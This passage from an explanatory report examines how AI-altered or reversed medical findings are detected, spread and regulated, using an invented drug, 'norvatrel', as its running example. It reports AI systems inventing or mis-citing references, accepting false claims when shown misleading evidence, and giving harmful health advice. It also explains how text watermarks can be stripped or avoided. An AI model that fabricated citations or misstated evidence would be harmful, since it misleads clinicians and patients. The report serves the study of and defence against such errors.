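A similar problem arose in an audit of real medical guidelines with *Med-V1*, a small model that checks claims against articles. Its developers used it to compare about 57,000 guideline statements with the articles they cited, and it marked about 5% as partly or strongly contradicted. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these flags and confirmed 32 as real errors. The others included badly worded claims, mistakes by the model, and cases that the abstract alone couldn't settle.

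One confirmed error was a statement that exercise before a knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The cited trial had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. Only about one in three of the sampled flags was a real error, but the tool is still useful. If that rate held for all of the roughly 2,700 flags, more than 800 guideline statements would have been wrong about their sources. The annotators reviewed only flagged statements, so nobody knows how many errors *Med-V1* missed.

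### How to compare a claim with its source

A checker with access to the original research can test the finding directly. The first step is to extract a claim that makes sense on its own and includes the treatment, comparison, outcome and direction, such as "Norvatrel increased hospital admissions compared with placebo in adults with heart failure". The checker should extract every statement of the main result, because a careless reversal may have changed only some of them.

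The next step is to find the paper or the trial's public record. This is easy if the abstract includes a registration number, which leads to an entry in a database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Someone who alters a copy of the abstract can't alter that entry. But many registered trials have no results that a program could easily use. For *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) started with 57,422 trials with posted results, but only 5,751 had a suitable comparison between two groups with a P value for a main outcome.

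Without a registration number or a citation, the checker has to search. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested this on 1,752 health claims from five collections. For claims whose source paper they knew, a search of PubMed put that paper in the top ten results only 22% of the time. They also measured how well language models judged the claims with different kinds of help, using the macro F1 score:

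| What the models received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 33.1 |
| The claim and PubMed search results | 34.3 |
| The claim and the correct evidence | 64.8 |

The correct evidence almost doubled the score, while the search results barely changed it. For smaller programs built only to classify claims, the search results lowered the average from 54.7 to 38.6. A real biomedical abstract on the right subject can still have no bearing on the claim. Some of the claims came from public-health news, and PubMed may be the wrong place to check those. The search should therefore work better for a rewritten abstract that keeps the names and numbers of the original trial.

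The third step is to line up the treatment, comparison and outcome in the claim with those in the source. A difference in wording or numbers doesn't show that anyone reversed the result, as these versions of the norvatrel finding illustrate:

| Version | Group with more admissions |
|---|---|
| Original: Norvatrel reduced admissions compared with placebo (relative risk 0.75) | Placebo |
| Honest rewording: Admissions were more common on placebo than on norvatrel (relative risk 1.33) | Placebo |
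| Reversal: Admissions were more common on norvatrel than on placebo (relative risk 1.33) | Norvatrel |

An accurate rewording of a finding can replace "reduced" with "more common" and a ratio of 0.75 with 1.33 and still report the same result, because swapping the groups being compared inverts the ratio (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). A program that looked only for changed verbs and numbers would wrongly flag it. It's safer to ask which group did worse in each version and compare the answers.

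Trial records can make a reversed claim harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that ClinicalTrials.gov identifies the experimental and comparison groups in its description of a trial's design but not in its results, where the groups may also have different names. They used a program to match the names by cosine similarity. If such a program swaps the two groups, it may reject a true claim or accept a reversed one.

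The last step is to decide whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. *VerifAI* (2026) describes a medical search engine that does this for its own answers. The engine retrieves the PubMed abstract cited for each claim and classifies the relationship between the abstract and the claim as support, contradiction or no evidence. The norvatrel trial's stroke result belongs in the third category because it neither supports nor contradicts a claim that the drug prevents strokes.

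### How well programs judge the evidence

Zhang and colleagues built CliniFact, a dataset of 1,970 pairs of claims and abstracts from 992 trials. Each claim follows a template and is about one comparison, for example that the drug cilostazol is no worse than aspirin at preventing strokes. A program has to decide whether the abstract provides evidence for the claim, is inconclusive, or doesn't contain enough information. After training on the same part of the dataset, BioBERT got 80.2% of the answers right, and Llama 3 70B, a far larger model, got 53.6%.

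Llama's result is even worse than it looks, because a program that always answered "not enough information" would have scored 57.6%. That was the right answer for 227 of the 394 test pairs. Even a high score on CliniFact wouldn't show that a program could detect a reversal. Zhang and colleagues first labelled a claim as positive if its P value was below 0.05, and swapping the arms of a trial doesn't change the P value. Reviewers later corrected the test labels by hand, but the dataset still has no separate label for a result that went the other way.

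In *CoSMis*, Cao, Nair and colleagues worked with whole news articles instead of single claims. Their dataset has 2,400 articles about COVID-19, half reliable and half unreliable. People wrote half of each group and language models wrote the rest. The researchers paired each article with up to three scientific abstracts and asked models to judge whether the article was reliable.

The best method had GPT-4 summarise the article and then check it for five problems: disagreement with the evidence, correlation presented as causation, inaccurate details, overgeneralisation, and missing context. GPT-4 classified 75.5% of the articles correctly, with 80% accuracy on those written by people and 71% on those written by models. The published scores imply that it caught about 80% of the unreliable articles written by people but only about 45% of those written by models.

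This doesn't prove that models write more convincing falsehoods than people do, because the articles differed in content as well as authorship. The unreliable human articles came largely from dubious websites, while the machine-written ones started from abstracts in respected journals. Cao and colleagues also chose the evidence with a word-based search, which may not always have returned the abstract behind a false article. Still, an article derived from a genuine abstract is closer to a reversed finding than a typical story from a dubious website, and GPT-4 accepted more than half of the false articles derived this way.

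### When a genuine paper seems to support a false claim

A program can have the right paper and still misjudge a claim about it. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, using MissciPlus, the extension of MISSCI mentioned earlier. MissciPlus links 114 false arguments to passages from the papers they misrepresent. Two biology students with experience of medical misinformation checked the links.

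The researchers first tested fact-checking programs that had scored 82% to 91% on the datasets they were trained for. The programs judged 37% to 56% of 84 false claims from MissciPlus to be supported. When given only a passage that exposed a claim's flaw, they tended to answer that there wasn't enough information, much as they did with irrelevant passages.

General-purpose language models had another weakness. Many already knew that the false claims were false, but changed their answers after receiving passages from the misrepresented papers. The table shows how often each model judged a claim to be true:

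| Model | False claims, no evidence | False claims, with passages | True claims, no evidence | True claims, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 27.4% | 49.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 38.9% | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 | 8.3% | 44.4% | 68.7% | 80.3% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 23.8% | 29.7% | 58.7% |

Providing the evidence made GPT-4 much more likely to accept a false claim but only slightly more likely to accept a true one. To reject the hydroxychloroquine claim described earlier, a model has to identify that the study used infected cells in a laboratory, not patients, and account for that difference when assessing the claim.

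The MissciPlus claims resemble partial distortions, so a full reversal should be easier to catch. But Glockner and colleagues didn't include reversed findings for comparison, and the models they used are now old.

### Results for newer models

The test for *Med-V1* covered 14,274 claim-article pairs, each labelled as support, contradiction or not enough information. GPT-5 and the other large models averaged 71.7% to 73.6% correct. *Med-V1* did about as well with only three billion parameters, so a hospital or journal could run such checks cheaply on its own computers.

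Those scores probably understate the programs' accuracy. Two annotators reviewed 200 of *Med-V1*'s apparent errors and decided that 139 shouldn't count as errors, because the model's answer was also acceptable or the claim itself was flawed. If that share held for all its errors, its true error rate would be about 8%, not 27%. This estimate is rough because the annotators didn't look for bad labels among the answers that counted as correct.

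An 8% error rate would be good enough for many purposes, but too high for the program to screen abstracts on its own. If it wrongly flagged 8% of 9,900 genuine abstracts, it would raise 792 false alarms, more than the imaginary detector did. The stronger models released since GPT-5 may well make fewer mistakes.

None of these figures measures how well a program can compare a reversed abstract with its original. Researchers could test this by giving a program an original abstract together with either a faithful paraphrase or a reversal. The paraphrases would show how often the program raised false alarms. The same model would write both versions, so the program couldn't rely on signs of AI writing to identify the reversals.

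### When the source can't settle the question

The simplest reason a comparison fails is that the checker can't get the source. If a paper is behind a paywall, the checker may have only its abstract, which can leave out the detail needed to judge the claim. This also limits research on fact-checking. Glockner and colleagues had to leave out more than a third of MISSCI's arguments because the full studies weren't in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers.

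A citation may also point to a paper that doesn't exist or to the wrong one. *Med-V1* tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 40 medical questions, asking for references in several formats. In three common medical formats, 61% to 83% of the references matched an article in PubMed. The study counted the rest as fabricated, although some may have been real references with errors or references to publications outside PubMed. Roughly half of the matched references in ordinary formats didn't support the claim, according to *Med-V1*.

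The results were worse when the models had to cite PubMed identification numbers. Every number matched a real article, but the cited articles did not support 85.7% of GPT-5's claims and 96.3% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 cited a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers. Checking that a reference exists, as some journals do, would catch none of these errors.

Even when a checker has the right papers, they may disagree for legitimate reasons. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, give the example of vitamin D and falls in older people. One set of evidence reports fewer falls with vitamin D and calcium, while a trial of a high dose given once a year reports more. A checker that ignored the dose could compare an accurate abstract from one study with the other study and wrongly conclude that the abstract's claim had been reversed.

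A checker needs to know which papers describe the same trial, because two trials with opposite results can both be right, but two papers that report the same result from one trial in opposite directions can't. Krishna and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 which of two papers came from an independent trial, and it answered correctly in all 30 attempts across three medical topics. But when it had to weigh the evidence for a claim, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all 15 attempts.

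On two further topics, it made that mistake in eight of ten attempts. It made none when instructed to group the papers by trial before judging them. These numbers are small, and the instruction had mixed effects on other models, but it would be easy to add to a checking program as a precaution.

Errors are hardest to detect when the source itself is wrong. All these methods rely on the published paper being correct, so they would have missed the error in the COPD trial and could have confirmed that bixonimania existed. A registry entry helps if someone altered the abstract after publication, but not if the researchers entered the same mistaken results in the registry. Only the trial's data or another team's study could then reveal the error.

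## How altered findings spread and where they can be stopped

Journals, search engines and social media companies could all compare a rewritten abstract with its source before passing it on. How much effort they should put into this depends on how often altered findings reach the public. Most of the available evidence is about two related problems that are easier to count: papers that people wrote with a chatbot without disclosing it, and references to studies that don't exist.

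### Chatbot-written papers on Google Scholar

Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work, lists papers from anyone who meets its technical requirements, with or without a university post. For *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024), researchers searched it for two phrases that ChatGPT often used to describe the limits of its knowledge. People who paste a chatbot's answer into a paper without reading it sometimes leave such phrases in. The search returned 227 papers, and the researchers suspected the authors of 139 of using ChatGPT deceptively or without disclosing it:

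| Where the paper appeared | All subjects | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Journals listed in recognised indexes | 19 | 4 |
| Other journals | 89 | 13 |
| Student papers | 19 | 1 |
| Working papers, mostly preprints | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 139 | 20 |

This method finds only the most careless authors. Someone who had a model reverse the norvatrel abstract would probably read the result and delete any such phrase. The 139 papers show that undisclosed chatbot text gets into academic search results, but not how much.

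### Invented references in medical papers

In a much larger audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title didn't appear in any of four large research databases, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

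That is only about one reference in 24,000, but the problem is growing fast. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, which is about a tenfold rise in the share of affected papers. The twelvefold rise in the headlines refers to fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about four to 56.9.

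Topaz and colleagues suspect that language models are largely responsible, but the audit couldn't establish the cause. Practical Neurology reports that they also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. The rate didn't start climbing until mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The team notes that papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, but that explains only part of the delay. Authors may also have taken a while to start using the tools.

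The true number of fabricated references is probably higher. The audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and the team estimated how many of its flags were correct but not how many fabrications it missed.

Neither study counted reversed findings, and a paper can report its results backwards whether or not its references are real. But the two studies are evidence that journals and search engines let through errors that are fairly easy to check, so they would probably let through some reversed findings too.

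Known cases of deception with AI also tend to take other forms. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports about invented "AI influencers" who give health advice and about deepfake videos of real doctors. These rely on a false identity rather than a reworded trial. Bixonimania did spread from fake preprints to chatbots' answers, but its inventor was running a test.

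### How much cheap misinformation matters

Language models make false health text very easy to produce. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which researchers used a language model to write 102 false articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes, more than 17,000 words, in 65 minutes. Researchers disagree about whether making such text easier to produce leads more people to believe false things.

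Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that language models mostly don't increase the spread of misinformation, because demand limits it, not supply. The web already contains far more misinformation than people read. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, while a small group of very active users consume most of the misinformation, often because they distrust institutions or have strong political loyalties. Writing false stories was easy before ChatGPT, and language models don't change the harder part, which is getting people to see them.

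They accept that AI could make false text look more professional, but add that it can also help honest writers. They cite an estimate that, because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to give misinformation the advantage. Later events gave their view some support. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted from AI did not happen.

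The argument about demand fits vaccine myths better than reversed abstracts. People who share myths often want to believe them, whereas a doctor who looks up norvatrel wants to know whether it works, and will get a false answer if the search returns the reversed abstract. Few texts about norvatrel exist, so the abstract also has little competition for the doctor's attention. But the argument about distribution still applies, because someone has to get the altered abstract into a database, a search result or a chatbot's answer.

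Simon, Altay and Mercier also largely set aside false information that models produce by accident. They saw no clear way for such errors to spread from well-meaning users and become a serious risk to society. That was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now. DeVerna and colleagues cite a survey showing that, by March 2026, about a third of US adults used AI for health information or advice. A chatbot that makes the same mistake in many conversations can mislead many people without any of them sharing it.

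DeVerna and colleagues argue that nobody outside the AI companies can measure how much harm this causes. They give the example of a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned of the ChatGPT conversation only after days of treatment and couldn't retrieve it, so they never found out exactly what it contained.

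Harm from a commercial chatbot's medical advice is harder to trace than other kinds of medical harm, because only the user and the company can see the conversation. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's notes, and regulators collect reports of drug side effects to find patterns. Chatbot users may not notice the harm either, since someone wrongly told that their symptoms are harmless may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation.

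This would explain the lack of evidence of harm even if harm were common, but it doesn't show that harm is common. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, published in October 2026, found very little evidence linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. The sceptics' data can't settle the question either, because the data measure which websites and posts people see, not what chatbots tell them.

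To replace guesses about how often its models reverse medical findings, an AI company could let independent researchers compare a random sample of the models' answers about treatments with the studies behind them. If the researchers checked 3,000 answers and found no reversed findings, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. The check would not show how many people acted on wrong answers.

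### Journals and preprint servers

Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals check references automatically before sending a paper to reviewers. They also want publishers to screen papers already published and to add information about research integrity to each article's record. At the time of their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Fabrication was 57% more common in review articles than in other papers, and treatment guidelines often rely on reviews.

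Some institutions have introduced penalties. The preprint server arXiv threatens a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented sources. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that a made-up citation can amount to misconduct under US federal rules when citations serve as a paper's data. Chatbots continue to invent references, so even careful authors have to watch for them. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, published in October 2026, every AI tool tested except the medical service OpenEvidence invented references, usually from its first answer.

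Checking that references exist wouldn't catch a reversed norvatrel abstract that cited the right papers. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* advises authors to check that each paper a model suggests exists, and also to open it and confirm that it supports the claim. Programs can do part of this work, but they make too many mistakes to do it alone, as the previous section explained.

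An editor can check a paper more directly by comparing its main result with the one in the trial's registry entry, as described in the previous section. But a recent trial's results may not be in the registry yet, and reading the entries takes time.

If a false paper gets through anyway, the journal can retract it but can't remove the copies on other sites. The 20 health papers in the Google Scholar study appeared at 46 web addresses on 20 sites. Retraction can also be slow; the bixonimania preprint stayed online for 23 months. According to the Google Scholar study, retractions can also strengthen conspiracy theories, because people who distrust scientists may see a retraction as an attempt to hide something.

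If someone alters a copy of a correct paper and posts it elsewhere, retraction doesn't help, because the journal's own version is right. The journal can publish a warning and ask the other website to remove the copy, but the website may refuse.

### Search engines, social media and chatbots

Google Scholar shows journal articles alongside student essays and preprints, and users can't limit a search to peer-reviewed work. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* suggests adding such filters. By the study's figures, a filter for indexed journals would have hidden 120 of the 139 suspect papers, including 16 of the 20 on health. It would also have hidden legitimate preprints, where new findings often appear first. It would still have shown the reversed COPD trial, because JAMA is an indexed journal.

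DeVerna and colleagues recommend a stricter approach for chatbots and AI search summaries, with companies treating health questions as a separate, higher-risk category and answering them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. This would keep out an altered abstract on an unknown website, but also the genuine norvatrel trial until a society had vetted it, and patients might ask about the new drug long before then. A less restrictive option would be to allow unvetted studies but require the chatbot to link to the journal's or registry's version, which would make an altered copy easier to spot.

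They also recommend that social media platforms label AI-generated health content and not distribute it widely until experts have checked it. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that health agencies can't review the millions of personalised messages AI systems might produce. Platforms could more realistically save expert review for treatment claims that are already spreading quickly, though this would do little to stop a false finding that reaches only a few specialists.

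A reporting system could catch some errors that filters miss. DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a right to see their own health conversations, which they could then show to a doctor. Companies would contribute to a shared record of harmful answers, much like the one for drug side effects. If several patients stopped taking norvatrel after reading similar answers, their doctors could report it and investigators could look for a common source. But a doctor has to recognise the error first, and the German doctors described earlier often failed to do that. Many errors might therefore go unreported.

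Researchers could look for unreported errors if companies gave them access to the data. EU law already requires the largest online platforms to provide some access, but according to DeVerna and colleagues, the platforms have fallen well short of complying. Wider access would expose sensitive medical conversations to more people, so it would need strict rules about who could read them.

### Watermarks and provenance records

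A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In one well-known design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose words from one half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 140 did, the count would be more than five standard deviations above average, and a program with the key could flag the text as almost certainly written by the model.

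The watermark's pattern only works when the model has a choice of words, as it does when writing a new summary of the norvatrel trial. A model that copies the abstract and changes "reduced" to "increased" has almost no choice, because the original determines nearly all the other words. Someone could also have a model write an accurate summary and then reverse the verb by hand. The watermark would survive but look the same as it did on the accurate version.

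People can also avoid watermarks. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch off a watermark that the software adds as it generates text, or have another model rewrite the output. Metadata, which is information stored with a file, is even easier to lose, because copying the text into an email or a web form usually leaves it behind.

A provenance record documents where a text came from. A journal could, for example, publish a digital signature with each abstract, calculated from its exact wording. If anyone changed a word, the signature would no longer match. This is a good way to detect altered copies presented as the original. But an accurate summary or translation wouldn't match either, so a failed match doesn't show that the finding has changed. A forger could also leave out the signature, and most readers wouldn't notice unless journals used signatures routinely.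 Nor would a signature reveal an error in the original. The first version of the COPD trial reported its result backwards, and its signature would still have been valid.

### Warnings and corrections for readers

The last chance to limit the damage is to warn readers in advance or correct the error afterwards. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* tested both in two experiments with a total of 1,223 people. Participants read a misleading article that AI had written, and the researchers measured how much it influenced their reasoning:

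| What participants received | Effect on the article's influence |
|---|---|
| A warning about AI as a source, before reading | No significant reduction in either experiment |
| A disclaimer, or a message meant to increase trust | No effect (tested in the first experiment only) |
| A correction of the content, after reading | A clear reduction (tested in the second experiment only) |
| Both the warning and the correction | The influence disappeared |

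The warning did make people trust AI-generated information less in general. On its own, it could make readers doubt accurate AI summaries while giving them little protection against false ones, though the experiments don't rule out a small benefit.

The article influenced people whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI. Labelling a text as AI-generated may therefore not protect readers on its own, although labels could work differently on real platforms than in an experiment.

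Corrections worked better, but they take more preparation. Somebody has to find the error and know the right answer before writing that norvatrel lowered admissions from 20% to 15%. The correction then has to reach the people who saw the false version. The researchers could ensure that in their experiment, but a journal usually can't, especially if readers got the finding from a chatbot. An AI company that kept records of its answers and sources could notify those users, but it would have to be willing to store and search their medical conversations.

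Having AI write the corrections could cause new problems. DeVerna and colleagues cite their own 2024 study, which found that fact-checks from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to disclose some uses of AI-generated text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers, which develop AI systems, must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read and make available a way to detect the marks. Deployers, which use AI systems professionally, must visibly label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, including public health.

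Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that a July amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) require providers to mark summaries, as well as paraphrases that go beyond minor corrections and change a text's style, structure and meaning. Providers don't have to mark translations or corrections of spelling and grammar. The exception for standard editing doesn't cover edits that materially change the meaning, so a model that altered only the verb in the norvatrel abstract would probably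 not qualify. A translation that accidentally reversed the finding might go unmarked, because nobody would know that its meaning had changed.

For deployers, the European Commission (2026) gives an example close to medical research. A lifestyle website that uses AI to alter parts of an article comparing how different diets affect a disease must label the article, unless it has gone through proper human review. Here is how the rules seem to apply to norvatrel:

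| Use of AI | Must the AI company mark the output? | Must the user label it? |
|---|---|---|
| A journal has a model correct the grammar of the abstract | No | No |
| A health website publishes a model's summary without review | Yes | Yes |
| An editor at the website checks the summary and takes responsibility for it | Yes | No |
| A patient reads a chatbot's summary in private | Yes | No |
| A private individual has a model reverse the abstract and posts it online | Yes | No |

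The last row shows an important gap. The Act doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts a reversed finding to frighten patients doesn't have to label it. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts must label them, but a person who sets out to deceive is unlikely to comply.

The exception for human review is the part of these rules that deals most directly with accuracy. The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantial changes after the review. An editor who followed these rules properly would have a good chance of noticing that a summary of the norvatrel trial had the result backwards.

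The label means only that AI produced or altered the text, not that the text is true or false. An unreviewed summary needs the same label whether it reports norvatrel's effect correctly or reverses it, and a reversal that someone types by hand needs no label. Readers who assume that labeled text is false will reject accurate summaries, and those who assume that unlabeled text is accurate may believe false ones.

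Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, which under Article 34 include negative effects on public health. The Commission expects the AI Act's machine-readable marks to help platforms find AI-generated content as part of this work. But a platform can have a reasonable plan for health misinformation and still miss a particular reversed abstract. The Digital Services Act also lets people report individual items as illegal content, but this helps only if some other law makes the abstract illegal.

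DeVerna and colleagues point out that in the United States, drug companies advertising to consumers must state a drug's risks as well as its benefits, and malpractice law covers doctors whose advice harms a patient. No equivalent of malpractice law covers chatbots. A law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is unclear whether this protection covers answers written by AI. DeVerna and colleagues want legislators to remove this protection for harmful AI-generated health content and to extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance.

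According to DeVerna and colleagues, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google in May 2026 over untrue statements about certain publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The court told Google not to repeat them. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite sources instead of just directing users to them. It also rejected the argument that advising users to check the results relieved Google of responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and concerned damage to reputations, not health. If other courts applied the same reasoning to medicine, a company could be liable for a summary that reversed a trial's finding, even if the paper it drew on was correct.
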